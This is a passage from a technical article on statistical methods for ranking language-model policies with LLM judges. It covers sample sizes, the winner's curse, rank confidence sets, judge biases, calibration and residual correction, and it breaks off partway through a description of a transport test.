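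The equal-gap case is also useful for planning because it is the hardest case in which every rival is at least Δ behind the best policy. Bechhofer showed in 1954 how to set the sample size from the desired probability of a correct ranking. In the approach that Milton and Rizvi trace to him, the experimenter chooses the smallest sample that guarantees the desired probability of picking the best policy whenever its lead is at least Δ. For 95% top-1 accuracy at the values above, five policies need about 470 prompts each and fifty need about 830, which raises the total from about 2,300 scores to about 41,000.

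A longer list also tends to have smaller gaps near the top. If five policies are evenly spaced between 0.70 and 0.78, neighbours are 0.02 apart. With fifty policies in the same range, the gap is only 0.0016, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 118,000 prompts. That effort is hardly worthwhile, because the second-best policy is only 0.0016 worse than the best. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, recommend aiming instead for a high probability of choosing a policy within a stated tolerance of the best. Unlike Bechhofer's guarantee, this one still applies when the top policies are nearly equal.

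Testing many policies can be worthwhile even when top-1 accuracy is low. Suppose the true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the team again has 5,000 scores and the same noise. The policy it chooses will be better than the average candidate by an expected 0.035 if it tests five policies and 0.061 if it tests fifty. With fifty, it will often miss the best one, and its average regret is about 0.006, but the best of fifty is usually much better than the best of five. This calculation assumes that the extra candidates are as promising as the first five and cost nothing to create. The team can also collect more scores for the leading policies as results come in, rather than splitting the scores evenly.

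### The winner's curse

The first-ranked policy's estimated value is too high on average, even if the estimator is unbiased for each individual policy, because people are more likely to select an option when they have overestimated it. This is called the *winner's curse* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, *Inference on Winners*, 2024).

The effect is largest when many policies are close in quality. Suppose fifty policies are equally good and each answers the same 100 prompts, with σ_d = 0.2. Each policy's own error has a standard deviation of 0.2/√200, or about 0.014, and the largest of fifty independent normal errors averages 2.25 standard deviations. The winner will appear 0.032 better than it is on average, more than the 0.02 gap the team hoped to find. With five equal policies and 1,000 prompts, the excess is only 0.005.

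The winner's curse inflates the top policy's reported value and its apparent improvement over the current product, but it does not change which policy ranks first. Landesberg and Narayan warn that scanning many policies makes this inflation worse, and recommend emphasizing comparisons chosen in advance.

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the winner again on new prompts. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) traces the traditional form of the problem to choosing a policy and evaluating it on the same data. The average score on new prompts does not have this bias because those prompts were not used to choose the winner. At the judge price in the running case, 1,000 more scores cost 14 cents. The team can measure the winner's improvement over the current product by running both on the new prompts.

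If no fresh prompts are available, the team can widen the confidence interval. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of policies. With fifty policies, each interval needs 99.9% confidence, so it extends 3.29 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. There is then at least a 95% chance that all fifty intervals, including the winner's, are correct.

This is more cautious than necessary if most of the fifty are far behind. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that focuses on policies with a realistic chance of winning. It gives nearly the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead, and the full correction when all the policies are close. The interval also tends to extend further below the estimate than above it, which is appropriate because the estimate is probably too high.

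Other methods calculate the distribution of the estimate given that this policy won. Zrnic and Fithian point out that the resulting intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close, and can have infinite expected length. Andrews and colleagues combine this approach with simultaneous intervals to limit the width. Their method assumes normally distributed errors, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of prompts.

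### Confidence sets for ranks

Fifty policies form 1,225 pairs. If all fifty were equally good and the team tested every pair at the 5% level, it would find about 61 significant differences by chance. Corrections for multiple comparisons prevent this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair, but they also make small differences harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models that imitate survey respondents, compares 37 models, which form 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, correcting for all 666 comparisons raises the minimum detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. If σ_d = 0.2, this means a rise from 0.056 to 0.096.

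The study uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which tests the pair with the strongest evidence first and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The 0.48 figure applies to the first and strictest step. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.02, dividing the 5% by the number of pairs raises the number of prompts needed from 784 to about 1,330 for five policies and 2,440 for fifty.

The corrected tests can also show which positions in the ranking are uncertain. A policy's *rank set* runs from one plus the number of policies significantly better than it to K minus the number significantly worse. Suppose five policies answer 150 prompts, σ_d is 0.2 for every pair, and the estimates are those in the table. With a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs, a difference must exceed 0.046 to be significant.

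| Policy | Estimate | Significantly better policies | Significantly worse policies | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | none | C, D, E | 1 to 2 |
| B | 0.78 | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.74 | A | E | 2 to 4 |
| D | 0.70 | A, B | E | 3 to 4 |
| E | 0.20 | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

The correction keeps the chance of declaring any false difference at or below 5%. If every declared difference is real, every policy's true rank lies within its set, so there is at least a 95% chance that all five sets are correct. With 800 prompts and the same estimates, all ten differences would be significant and each set would contain a single rank.

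*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) proves this guarantee using Tukey's method, which compares all pairs of averages and is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It applies the sets to 61 Dutch hospitals.

Rank sets become less useful as the list grows. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) ranked areas of the United States by measures of economic mobility. The sets were small for the 50 most populous commuting zones, but much less informative when the ranking included every zone. *csranks* (2024) describes free software that can calculate a set for one chosen item, sets that are all valid together, or a list of the items that could belong in the top few. A set for one item needs a weaker correction than sets that must all be valid together,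 so a team that cares only about its current product's position can use the single set.

A team that only wants the best policy can instead compute a set that contains it with, say, 95% confidence. In the table, that set would be A and B, since no policy is significantly better than either. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) traces this idea to work by Bechhofer and Shanti Gupta in the 1950s and to the "model confidence set" that Peter Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2011. The set may contain many policies if the evidence is weak, and it can't reliably shrink to one if two policies are tied for best.

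The ordinary guarantee applies to a sample size fixed in advance. A team that checks the results repeatedly and stops when the set looks small enough is more likely to exclude the best policy by mistake. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) gives a version that limits the overall chance of this mistake across all checks.

### A test with speech systems

Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, measured how much data a stable ranking needed in practice. They studied text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, with human raters instead of an automatic judge. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons, each a choice between two systems reading the same sentence. The researchers combined the choices into one score per system, then checked how many raters and sentences they needed to reproduce the full ranking with a Spearman correlation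 of at least 0.95.

| Systems ranked | Sentences needed, with 200 raters | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 500 | not given separately |
| 5 | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| 7 | about 1,000 | about 100 |

Seven systems unexpectedly needed fewer raters than five. The correlation threshold may explain this, because it was easier to meet with the longer list. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems, which fails, but only to 0.96 with seven, which passes. The full ranking also included the smaller samples' own votes, which makes agreement more likely.

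Much of the order was also easy to find because the systems differed widely, with the best winning 70% of its comparisons and the worst 19%. The second and third systems were statistically indistinguishable even with all the data. They were only about 5 points apart on the study's scale, while the 95% intervals with 200 raters and five systems averaged 17 points wide. A thousand sentences were enough to reproduce the broad order of these speech systems, but a team comparing language-model policies would need to work out its own number from its gaps and σ_d.

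## Ranking by raw judge averages

The simplest estimator is each policy's average judge score. The judge scores every response, and the team ranks the policies by their averages without collecting any oracle labels. The error rates worked out so far apply to this method only if the judge has the same bias on every policy.

### When judge error cancels

Let V_A be the value of policy A, and let β_A be the judge's bias on A, which is the average of judge score minus oracle label over the whole population of prompts. As the team adds prompts, A's average judge score approaches V_A + β_A. If A is better than B by a gap Δ, the difference between their judge averages approaches

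(V_A + β_A) − (V_B + β_B) = Δ + (β_A − β_B).

If the two biases are equal, they cancel and the true gap remains. If the judge overrates B relative to A by more than Δ, the difference is negative and B ranks first. The number of prompts does not appear in the expression. It matters only for how reliably the team obtains the answer that the judge gives in the long run:

chance of misordering = Φ(−(Δ + β_A − β_B)√n/σ_d),

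where σ_d is now the standard deviation of the differences in judge scores. With a gap of 0.02 and σ_d = 0.2, the chances are:

| Bias in favour of B | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,600 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 69% | 84% | 97.7% | 99.98% |

In the last row, the team has a better chance of choosing the right policy with 100 prompts than with 5,000.

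Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give a sufficient condition for ranking policies correctly. If the bias on every policy is smaller than half the smallest gap between policies, enough data will produce the correct ranking. To meet this condition with a gap of 0.02, the bias would have to stay below 0.01. In Sood's sample, it was 0.086 on the base policy. Biases are unlikely to be small enough, so a team using raw averages has to hope that they are similar across policies.

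### What a high agreement rate guarantees

Dorner and colleagues study judges that mark each response as right or wrong. As before, let θ be the true share of correct responses, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct response and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. Then

judge bias = (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) − (1 − q₁)θ.

The first term is the share of responses the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. In the earlier example, the judge had the same error rates on both policies and the biases were 0.06 and 0.08, so the gap between the policies shrank but their order stayed the same. When q₀ + q₁ is above 1, the order can reverse only if the judge's error rates differ between the policies.

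People often choose a judge by its agreement rate r, the share of responses on which it gives the same mark as the oracle. The judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects the remaining 1 − r. Its bias is the share wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so it can range from −(1 − r) to 1 − r. If the judge underrates the better policy by 1 − r and overrates the worse one by the same amount, the measured gap is 2(1 − r) smaller than the true gap. Dorner and colleagues conclude that an agreement rate of r on every policy guarantees the right order only for true gaps above 2(1 − r).

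With r = 0.85, roughly the agreement between judges and experts on MT-Bench, an early chatbot benchmark, the gap between two policies has to exceed 0.30 to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. Suppose that A answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly and B answers 55. On A, the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, so A scores 65%. On B, it accepts all 55 right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so B scores 70%. The judge is right about 85% of each policy's answers, but B scores higher despite being 25 points worse. To guarantee the order of two policies 0.02 apart, the agreement rate would have to be above 99% on both.

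This is a worst case, and few judges will err in exactly opposite directions on two policies. But another result in the same paper describes a fairly natural way for it to happen. Suppose a model judges yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every candidate is right whenever the judge is right and sometimes when the judge is wrong. The judge then ranks the candidates in the reverse of the correct order.

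For example, suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Candidate A gets those 80 and ten more right, and candidate B gets those 80 and five more. Both match the judge on those 80. On the other 20, they match it only when they are also wrong, which happens ten times for A and fifteen times for B, so A scores 90 and B scores 95. A perfect candidate would score 80, and the judge's own answers would score 100.

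A real model that is better overall can still be wrong where a worse one is right, although Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that better classifiers are mostly right where worse ones are. With more than two possible answers, two models can also be wrong in different ways, which weakens the effect.

Their demonstrations used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and models from 2024. GPT-4 (84% correct) supplied the labels for ranking Claude Sonnet and two fictitious models the researchers made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. By these labels, GPT-4 scores 100% and a perfect set of answers scores 84%. In a more realistic test, Llama-3 70B (79% correct) supplied the labels for ranking the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

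A third judge was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, but it kept both rankings almost intact. Its errors didn't depend on which model it was judging, so they averaged out.

### Measurements with newer judges

Those judges are now old, but newer judges' rankings can differ just as much from people's. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges choose between pairs of responses from nine 2025 models. The pairs came from 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which a user had already voted for one of the two responses. Han and Kim ranked the models by the users' votes and again by each judge's verdicts.

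They also examined 23 pairs of models in which users preferred one at least 60% of the time. They repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts and counted a pair as unsettled if, at every sample size, fewer than 95% of draws ranked the two models as users did.

| Judge | Kendall's τ with the users' ranking | Pairs in the users' order, of 36 | Unsettled pairs, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 34 | 1 |
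| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 21 | 16 |

The median τ was 0.67, below the researchers' prediction of more than 0.8. The choice of judge mattered far more than the number of verdicts. For the two best judges, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more of the users' votes.

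With only nine models, random disagreements could have produced any of the τ values, so these values alone do not prove that the judges' errors were systematic. Comparing the judges' preferences with the users' by provider gives better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher relative to their opponents than users did, and Google's 0.114 lower. Users ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the judges Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

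Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result. The votes also record what users liked, so the larger Claude models may have disagreed with the votes because these models gave more weight to correctness, though Han and Kim did not test this.

Their judges compared two responses at a time. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt tested something closer to the raw average by having judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a weak judge's marks put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order. A strong judge did much better, but Remeli and Hardt note that with frontier models it is hard to know whether a judge is weak or strong.

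### Length, style and family

A judge's bias differs between policies when it responds to a feature that is more common in some policies' answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured bias toward two such features by giving five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the content was identical, but one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

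| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting might deserve some credit for making an answer easier to read, but on 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is small, and a preference between two equal answers doesn't show how many points formatting would add to a score from 0 to 100. Still, a system prompt that asks for bullet points changes nearly every response, so even a small bonus per response would raise that policy's average by nearly the same amount.

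Judges can also favour responses from their own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare responses from all four. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's responses simply because they are better, so the researchers compared how much support the same responses got from a judge of their own family and from the other three. Judges from the same family gave them 6.7 percentage points more support on average. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known leaderboard, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models were smaller than that.

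One likely reason is familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

Judges also favour responses they wrote themselves. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Some of this may be due to incompetence, since a model that got a question wrong has trouble recognising that its answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

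The cause makes little difference for ranking. In Landesberg and Narayan's programming experiment, GPT-4o mini rated its own answers 6.5 points too high, and either explanation would fit. Choosing a judge from another provider is sensible but doesn't solve the problem. In Han and Kim's study, Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models but showed no clear preference for OpenAI's, while Haiku rated Anthropic's models lower than users did.

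In the running example, all five policies are Llama models and the judge comes from OpenAI, so family preference should affect their scores about equally. Length and style biases could still affect some policies more than others, since two of them have unusual system prompts.

### Compressed scores

Judges also tend to give most responses nearly the same score. Of the 480 labelled responses that Sood reanalysed, 61% received a judge score of exactly 0.85. The judge scored 86% of the responses at 0.85 or higher, while the oracle scored only 48% that high. Judge scores and oracle labels had a correlation of 0.39, so a linear fit would explain about 15% (0.39²) of the variation in the labels. The raw scores predicted the labels slightly less accurately than using the average label every time.

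Compression doesn't harm a ranking if it only changes the scale. If a judge compressed every score into half the range, the gap and σ_d would both halve, and the chance of misordering would stay the same. Giving most responses the same score is worse, because the scores then don't distinguish decent responses from excellent ones.

When judge scores understate the differences between policies, a smaller bias can also change the ranking. The correlation and standard deviations in Sood's sample imply that a response with an oracle label 0.10 higher received a judge score only about 0.023 higher on average. If the same held between policies, a true gap of 0.02 would shrink to less than 0.005 in the judge averages, and a slight bias toward the weaker policy's style could reverse the order.

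Judge averages reflect large gaps between policies much better than small ones. On the 20 prompts that the base and unhelpful policies shared, the oracle gap was 0.645 and the judge gap was 0.543. The clone and parallel universe policies were much closer to base, and the judge's average difference from base had the wrong sign for both, though these comparisons used very few prompts.

### When raw averages are good enough

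A correlation of 0.39 sounds too low to be useful, but a team ranking policies doesn't need accurate scores for single responses. Suppose that the judge's errors have nothing to do with which policy wrote the response, and that scores rise with labels in a straight line. The judge's gap, measured in standard deviations, is then 0.39 times the oracle's, so the team needs about 1/0.39², or 6.6, times as many prompts for the same error rate. At the prices in the running case, 6.6 judge scores cost about 40% as much as one oracle label. If the oracle is an expert who charges $2, they cost less than a thousandth as much. (This ignores the cost of generating the extra responses and any benefit from sharing prompts.)

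Raw averages are reasonable for discarding clearly bad policies or comparing versions of one model that write similarly, such as the same prompt at two temperature settings. They are a poor choice for comparing close candidates from different providers, or two system prompts that ask for different formats.

A team can't tell from the scores which situation it is in, and a second judge is only a partial check. Han and Kim compared judges on 23 pairs of models with a statistically clear human preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one pair that both got wrong. Haiku and Luna reached the same significant conclusion on only eight pairs, and seven of those were right. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 pairs without an answer.

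Oracle labels on each policy's responses test the bias directly, but a small number of labels can detect only a large bias. In Sood's sample, the difference between judge score and label has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If that holds for two policies and their errors are independent, 100 labels on each give 80% power to detect a difference in bias only if it is about 0.085 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes roughly 1,800 labels per policy. Because the judge correlates so weakly with the labels, this is nearly as many as the 2,000 or so needed to compare the two policies by labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove a related limit, that a judge no more accurate than the policy it scores can at best halve the number of labels needed.

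## Calibrating the judge and correcting its errors

Besides testing the judge for bias, a team can use oracle labels to correct its scores. It can learn which label to expect for each judge score, then average those expected labels for each policy. It can also measure the judge's average error on a policy and subtract it from the policy's average judge score. Either method can give accurate values, but whether the ranking improves depends largely on which policies' responses the team labels.

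### The direct estimator

Landesberg and Narayan recommend the *direct estimator*, which has four steps:

1. Run every policy on the same prompts and score all the responses with the judge.
2. Buy oracle labels for a random slice of one policy's responses (the base policy in the running case).
3. Fit a map from judge score to expected oracle label.
4. Apply the map to every judge score of every policy, and average the results for each policy.

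For the third step they use *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest fit to the labels among all maps that never fall as the score rises. The procedure sorts the labelled responses by judge score. Wherever a label is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the sequence no longer falls. With six labelled responses, the result might look like this:

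| Judge score | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle label | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Expected label | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both lower rows average 0.633, because merging never changes the overall mean. The map therefore removes the judge's average error on the labelled slice. It cannot extrapolate, so it would assign 0.30 to any score below 0.50, however bad the response was. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting a policy's value if the map is flat at the ends and more than 5% of the policy's scores fall outside the labelled range.

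The map never reverses two single responses, but it can reverse two policies' averages. Suppose each policy has two responses:

| Policy | Judge scores | Judge average | Expected labels | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.70, 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.55, 0.75 | 0.65 |

On this map, raising a score from 0.80 to 0.85 adds 0.20 to the expected label, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 adds nothing, so B benefits from its one high score without being penalized for its low one. Only a rising straight line always preserves the order of averages. A judge that marks responses right or wrong produces only two scores, and a straight line fits any map of two points, so calibrating such a judge on its marks alone cannot improve a ranking.

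A map based only on the score also gives the same expected label to every response with that score, even if the judge overrates long answers. The *two-stage* version first fits a smooth function that predicts the label from judge score and response length. It then ranks the responses by this prediction and runs isotonic regression on the ranks. A short response and a long one, both scored 0.85, can now have different expected labels. Adding length improved the ranking in the Arena experiment. The adjustment only covers features that the team includes, and it still assumes that length relates to the label, at a given score, in the same way for every policy as it did for the labelled one.

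### Residual correction

The second method needs labels on the policy whose value the team wants. Let S be the judge score and Y the oracle label of a random response. Then

V = E[Y] = E[S] + E[Y − S].

This holds however bad the judge is. The team can estimate the first term from n responses that have only a judge score, and the second from m labelled ones:

estimate = (average score of the n responses) + (average of Y − S over the m labelled responses).

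Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. It is unbiased if the team chooses the labelled responses at random, and because the two averages come from separate responses, its variance is

Var(S)/n + Var(Y − S)/m.

With a poor judge, Var(Y − S) can be larger than Var(Y), and the team would do better to average the labels and ignore the judge. The tuned version avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

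estimate = Ȳ + λ × (S̄ₙ − S̄ₘ),

where Ȳ is the average label, and S̄ₙ and S̄ₘ are the average scores of the unlabelled and labelled responses. Setting λ to 0 gives the label average, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. If σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of labels and scores, and ρ is their correlation, the variance is

σ_Y²/m − 2λρσ_Yσ_S/m + λ²σ_S²(1/m + 1/n).

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

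λ = ρσ_Y / [σ_S(1 + m/n)],

variance = (σ_Y²/m) × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)].

For example, suppose 250 responses are labelled and 4,750 are not, with the spread and correlation from Sood's sample (σ_Y = 0.227, σ_S = 0.132, ρ = 0.39). Suppose also that the labelled responses have an average label of 0.760 and an average score of 0.842, while the unlabelled ones have an average score of 0.838.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
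|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.760 | 0.0144 | 250 |
| Plain correction | 1 | 0.756 | 0.0136 | 277 |
| Tuned correction | 0.64 | 0.757 | 0.0133 | 292 |

The slightly higher scores in the labelled slice suggest its responses are slightly better than average, so both corrections lower the estimate. The gain in precision is small because the correlation is weak. Below a correlation of about 0.31, the plain version would be worse than the labels alone.

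In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that these methods differ only in how they predict a label from a score. The plain version uses the score itself, and the tuned version uses a multiple of it. Variance is lowest when the prediction is the true average label at each score, which isotonic regression tries to estimate. A team can therefore combine the two methods by averaging the calibrated scores and adding the average difference between the label and the calibrated score.

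The residuals must come from responses not used to fit the map. Isotonic regression preserves the mean, so its residuals on its own training labels average exactly zero, and a correction computed from them would do nothing. Landesberg and Narayan split the labels into five groups and predict each group from a map fitted to the other four.

### How many labels a judge can save

As the team adds judge scores, n/(n + m) approaches 1 and the variance approaches σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/m. Even free and unlimited judge scores are therefore worth no more than multiplying the number of labels by

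1/(1 − ρ²).

This factor is 1.18 for a correlation ρ of 0.39, about 2 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. For a comparison of two policies on shared prompts, ρ is the correlation between the difference in their labels and the difference in their scores.

Dorner and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong marks, no unbiased estimator that uses only the marks does better than the tuned correction. They also prove that when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the policy's own score, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2.

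Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, a policy is right on 90 and the judge agrees with the oracle on 90. If the judge's ten mistakes are five wrong rejections and five wrong acceptances, ρ² is 0.20 and the factor is 1.25. If all ten are wrong rejections, the factor is 1.8. A judge can even be useless despite a high agreement rate. If a policy is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts 95% of its responses at random agrees with the oracle 90.5% of the time. That judge has no bias on the policy, but its correlation with the labels is zero.

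The theorem's condition fails when the policy is weak. If the policy is right on only 60 of 100 prompts and the judge's ten mistakes are evenly split, the factor is 2.7. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many mistakes as the policy could reach a factor of 4. This agrees with their measurements on MMLU and MT-Bench, where the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks helped a little. The factor then slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate, but stayed below 2 for three strong rivals.

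The condition also assumes that judging a response is about as hard as producing one. Judging may be much easier if the judge has an answer key or can run the code. A team may therefore save more than half its labels when a frontier model judges small, cheap policies, but probably won't when a cheap model judges strong ones. Computing ρ on the team's own labelled responses gives the ceiling directly.

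The running case reduces the cost of judging from $55 to $4.05 by reusing one policy's labels for four others, which risks bias, and by using estimates that are less precise than 25,000 labels would give. This does not contradict the limit, which applies to unbiased estimates made from labels on the policy itself.

### Correcting right-or-wrong marks

If the judge marks responses only as right or wrong, the team can instead correct for its error rates. As before, q₁ and q₀ are its chances of accepting a correct response and rejecting an incorrect one. Lee and colleagues take their formula for the judge's average and solve it for the true share of correct responses:

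θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share the judge accepts. Rogan and Gladen published this *misclassification correction* in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often. A small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

The table compares the standard errors for a policy with θ = 0.60 and a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, given 200 random labels on that policy and unlimited judge marks.

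| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.035 |
| Misclassification correction | 0.044 |
| Plain residual correction | 0.030 |
| Tuned residual correction | 0.027 |

Here the misclassification correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction always has a higher variance than plain residual correction. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the method would not beat human labels alone with any of them. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough for the method to beat human labels alone.

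The misclassification correction has the advantage of working even when the calibration sample and the policy being evaluated have different shares of correct responses. Suppose the same judge is calibrated on a sample in which half the responses are correct. In that sample, 75% of the responses it accepts are correct, and so are 12.5% of those it rejects. Applying these percentages gives an estimate of 0.54 for a policy with θ = 0.60 and 0.52 for one with θ = 0.55. The policies are still in the right order, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.02. The misclassification correction would recover 0.60 and 0.55 exactly, because q₀ and q₁ do not depend on the share of correct responses.

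In this situation, calibration moves the estimate toward the calibration sample's average, with an error of

(1 − ρ²) × (average of the calibration sample − value of the policy).

This matters for ranking because policies of different quality have different shares of correct responses. If the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, calibration understates every gap between policies. If instead responses with the same score have the same expected label, whichever policy wrote them, calibration is right and the misclassification correction is wrong. The two assumptions cannot both hold when policies differ in quality, unless the judge is perfect.

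Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 Chatbot Arena preference pairs, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and an average J of 0.41. The root-mean-square error was 0.004 for continuous calibration and 0.061 for the misclassification correction, even with the best threshold for turning scores into marks. They then varied the share of pairs won by the first response in the calibration sample while keeping it at 51% in the test sample. Continuous calibration had a bias of −0.14 when the calibration share was 30% and +0.14 when it was 70%. The misclassification correction stayed within about 0.007 of the true value on average.

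Continuous calibration should have the smaller error when the samples match, since it doesn't divide by J and uses the full score. But an error of 0.004 looks too small. By the formula above, the biases of 0.14 imply that ρ² was about 0.3. At that value, reaching 0.004 would take about 11,000 random labels, more than the number of pairs in the experiment. Landesberg and Narayan's main accuracy measure subtracts an allowance for noise in the oracle average, which could explain part of the discrepancy if they used that measure here. The misclassification correction's reported error is also 15 times as large as continuous calibration's, while the variance formulas predict about 2.7 times. In their separate test with matching samples, the errors were 0.009 and 0.032, a more believable ratio of 3.6.

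### Labels on one policy or on all

The variance formulas assume that the labels come from the policy being evaluated. If the team learns q₀ and q₁ on one policy and reuses them for another, the correction can make the comparison less accurate. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 66% of the better policy's responses and 72% of the worse one's. The worse policy's confident style had lowered q₀ from 0.7 to 0.5. Applying the better policy's q₀ and q₁ to both gives estimates of 0.60 for the better policy and 0.70 for the worse one, although the true values are 0.60 and 0.55. The correction therefore increases the worse policy's apparent lead from 0.06 to 0.10.

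*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this amplification. The reused correction is a straight line with slope 1/J, so it multiplies every difference between judge averages by 1/J without changing the ranking. It can therefore make a wrong ranking look more decisive but can't correct it.

Fiedler also measured how far J varies, using questions from MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.67 on Qwen 2.5 7B's, so reusing a correction was reasonable. In biology, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. There, reusing a correction ranked the worse model higher, and the interval excluded the true value.

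Ameur and colleagues tested both approaches on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents whose successes and failures differed in ways that affected the judge. A correction learned once and reused had a bias of up to 0.245 and did not recover the full ranking in any of 250 repetitions. When they drew labels at random for every agent and applied a residual correction, the bias stayed below 0.003.

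Randomly sampling labels for every policy removes the bias but leaves fewer labels for each. If a team splits 250 labels evenly among five policies, each has 50. With the figures from Sood's sample, a tuned estimate then has a standard error of 0.030, and the standard error of the difference between two policies is about 0.042 if their errors are independent. The team would misorder two policies with a gap of 0.02 almost a third of the time. If the team instead uses all 250 labels on the base policy, the policies largely share the calibration error, so the ranking is far less noisy. However, the ranking is only right if the calibration also applies to the other policies.

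### The transport test

Reusing one policy's labels relies on transport. If f is the map learned on the base policy, the error in another policy's value is exactly its mean residual:

true value − calibrated estimate = E[Y − f(S)].

The *transport test* checks whether this mean is zero:

1. Buy oracle labels for a random sample of the other policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200.
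2. Subtract the expected label from each oracle label.
3. Test whether the average difference is zero, with a correction for the number of policies tested and an allowance for the uncertainty in the map.

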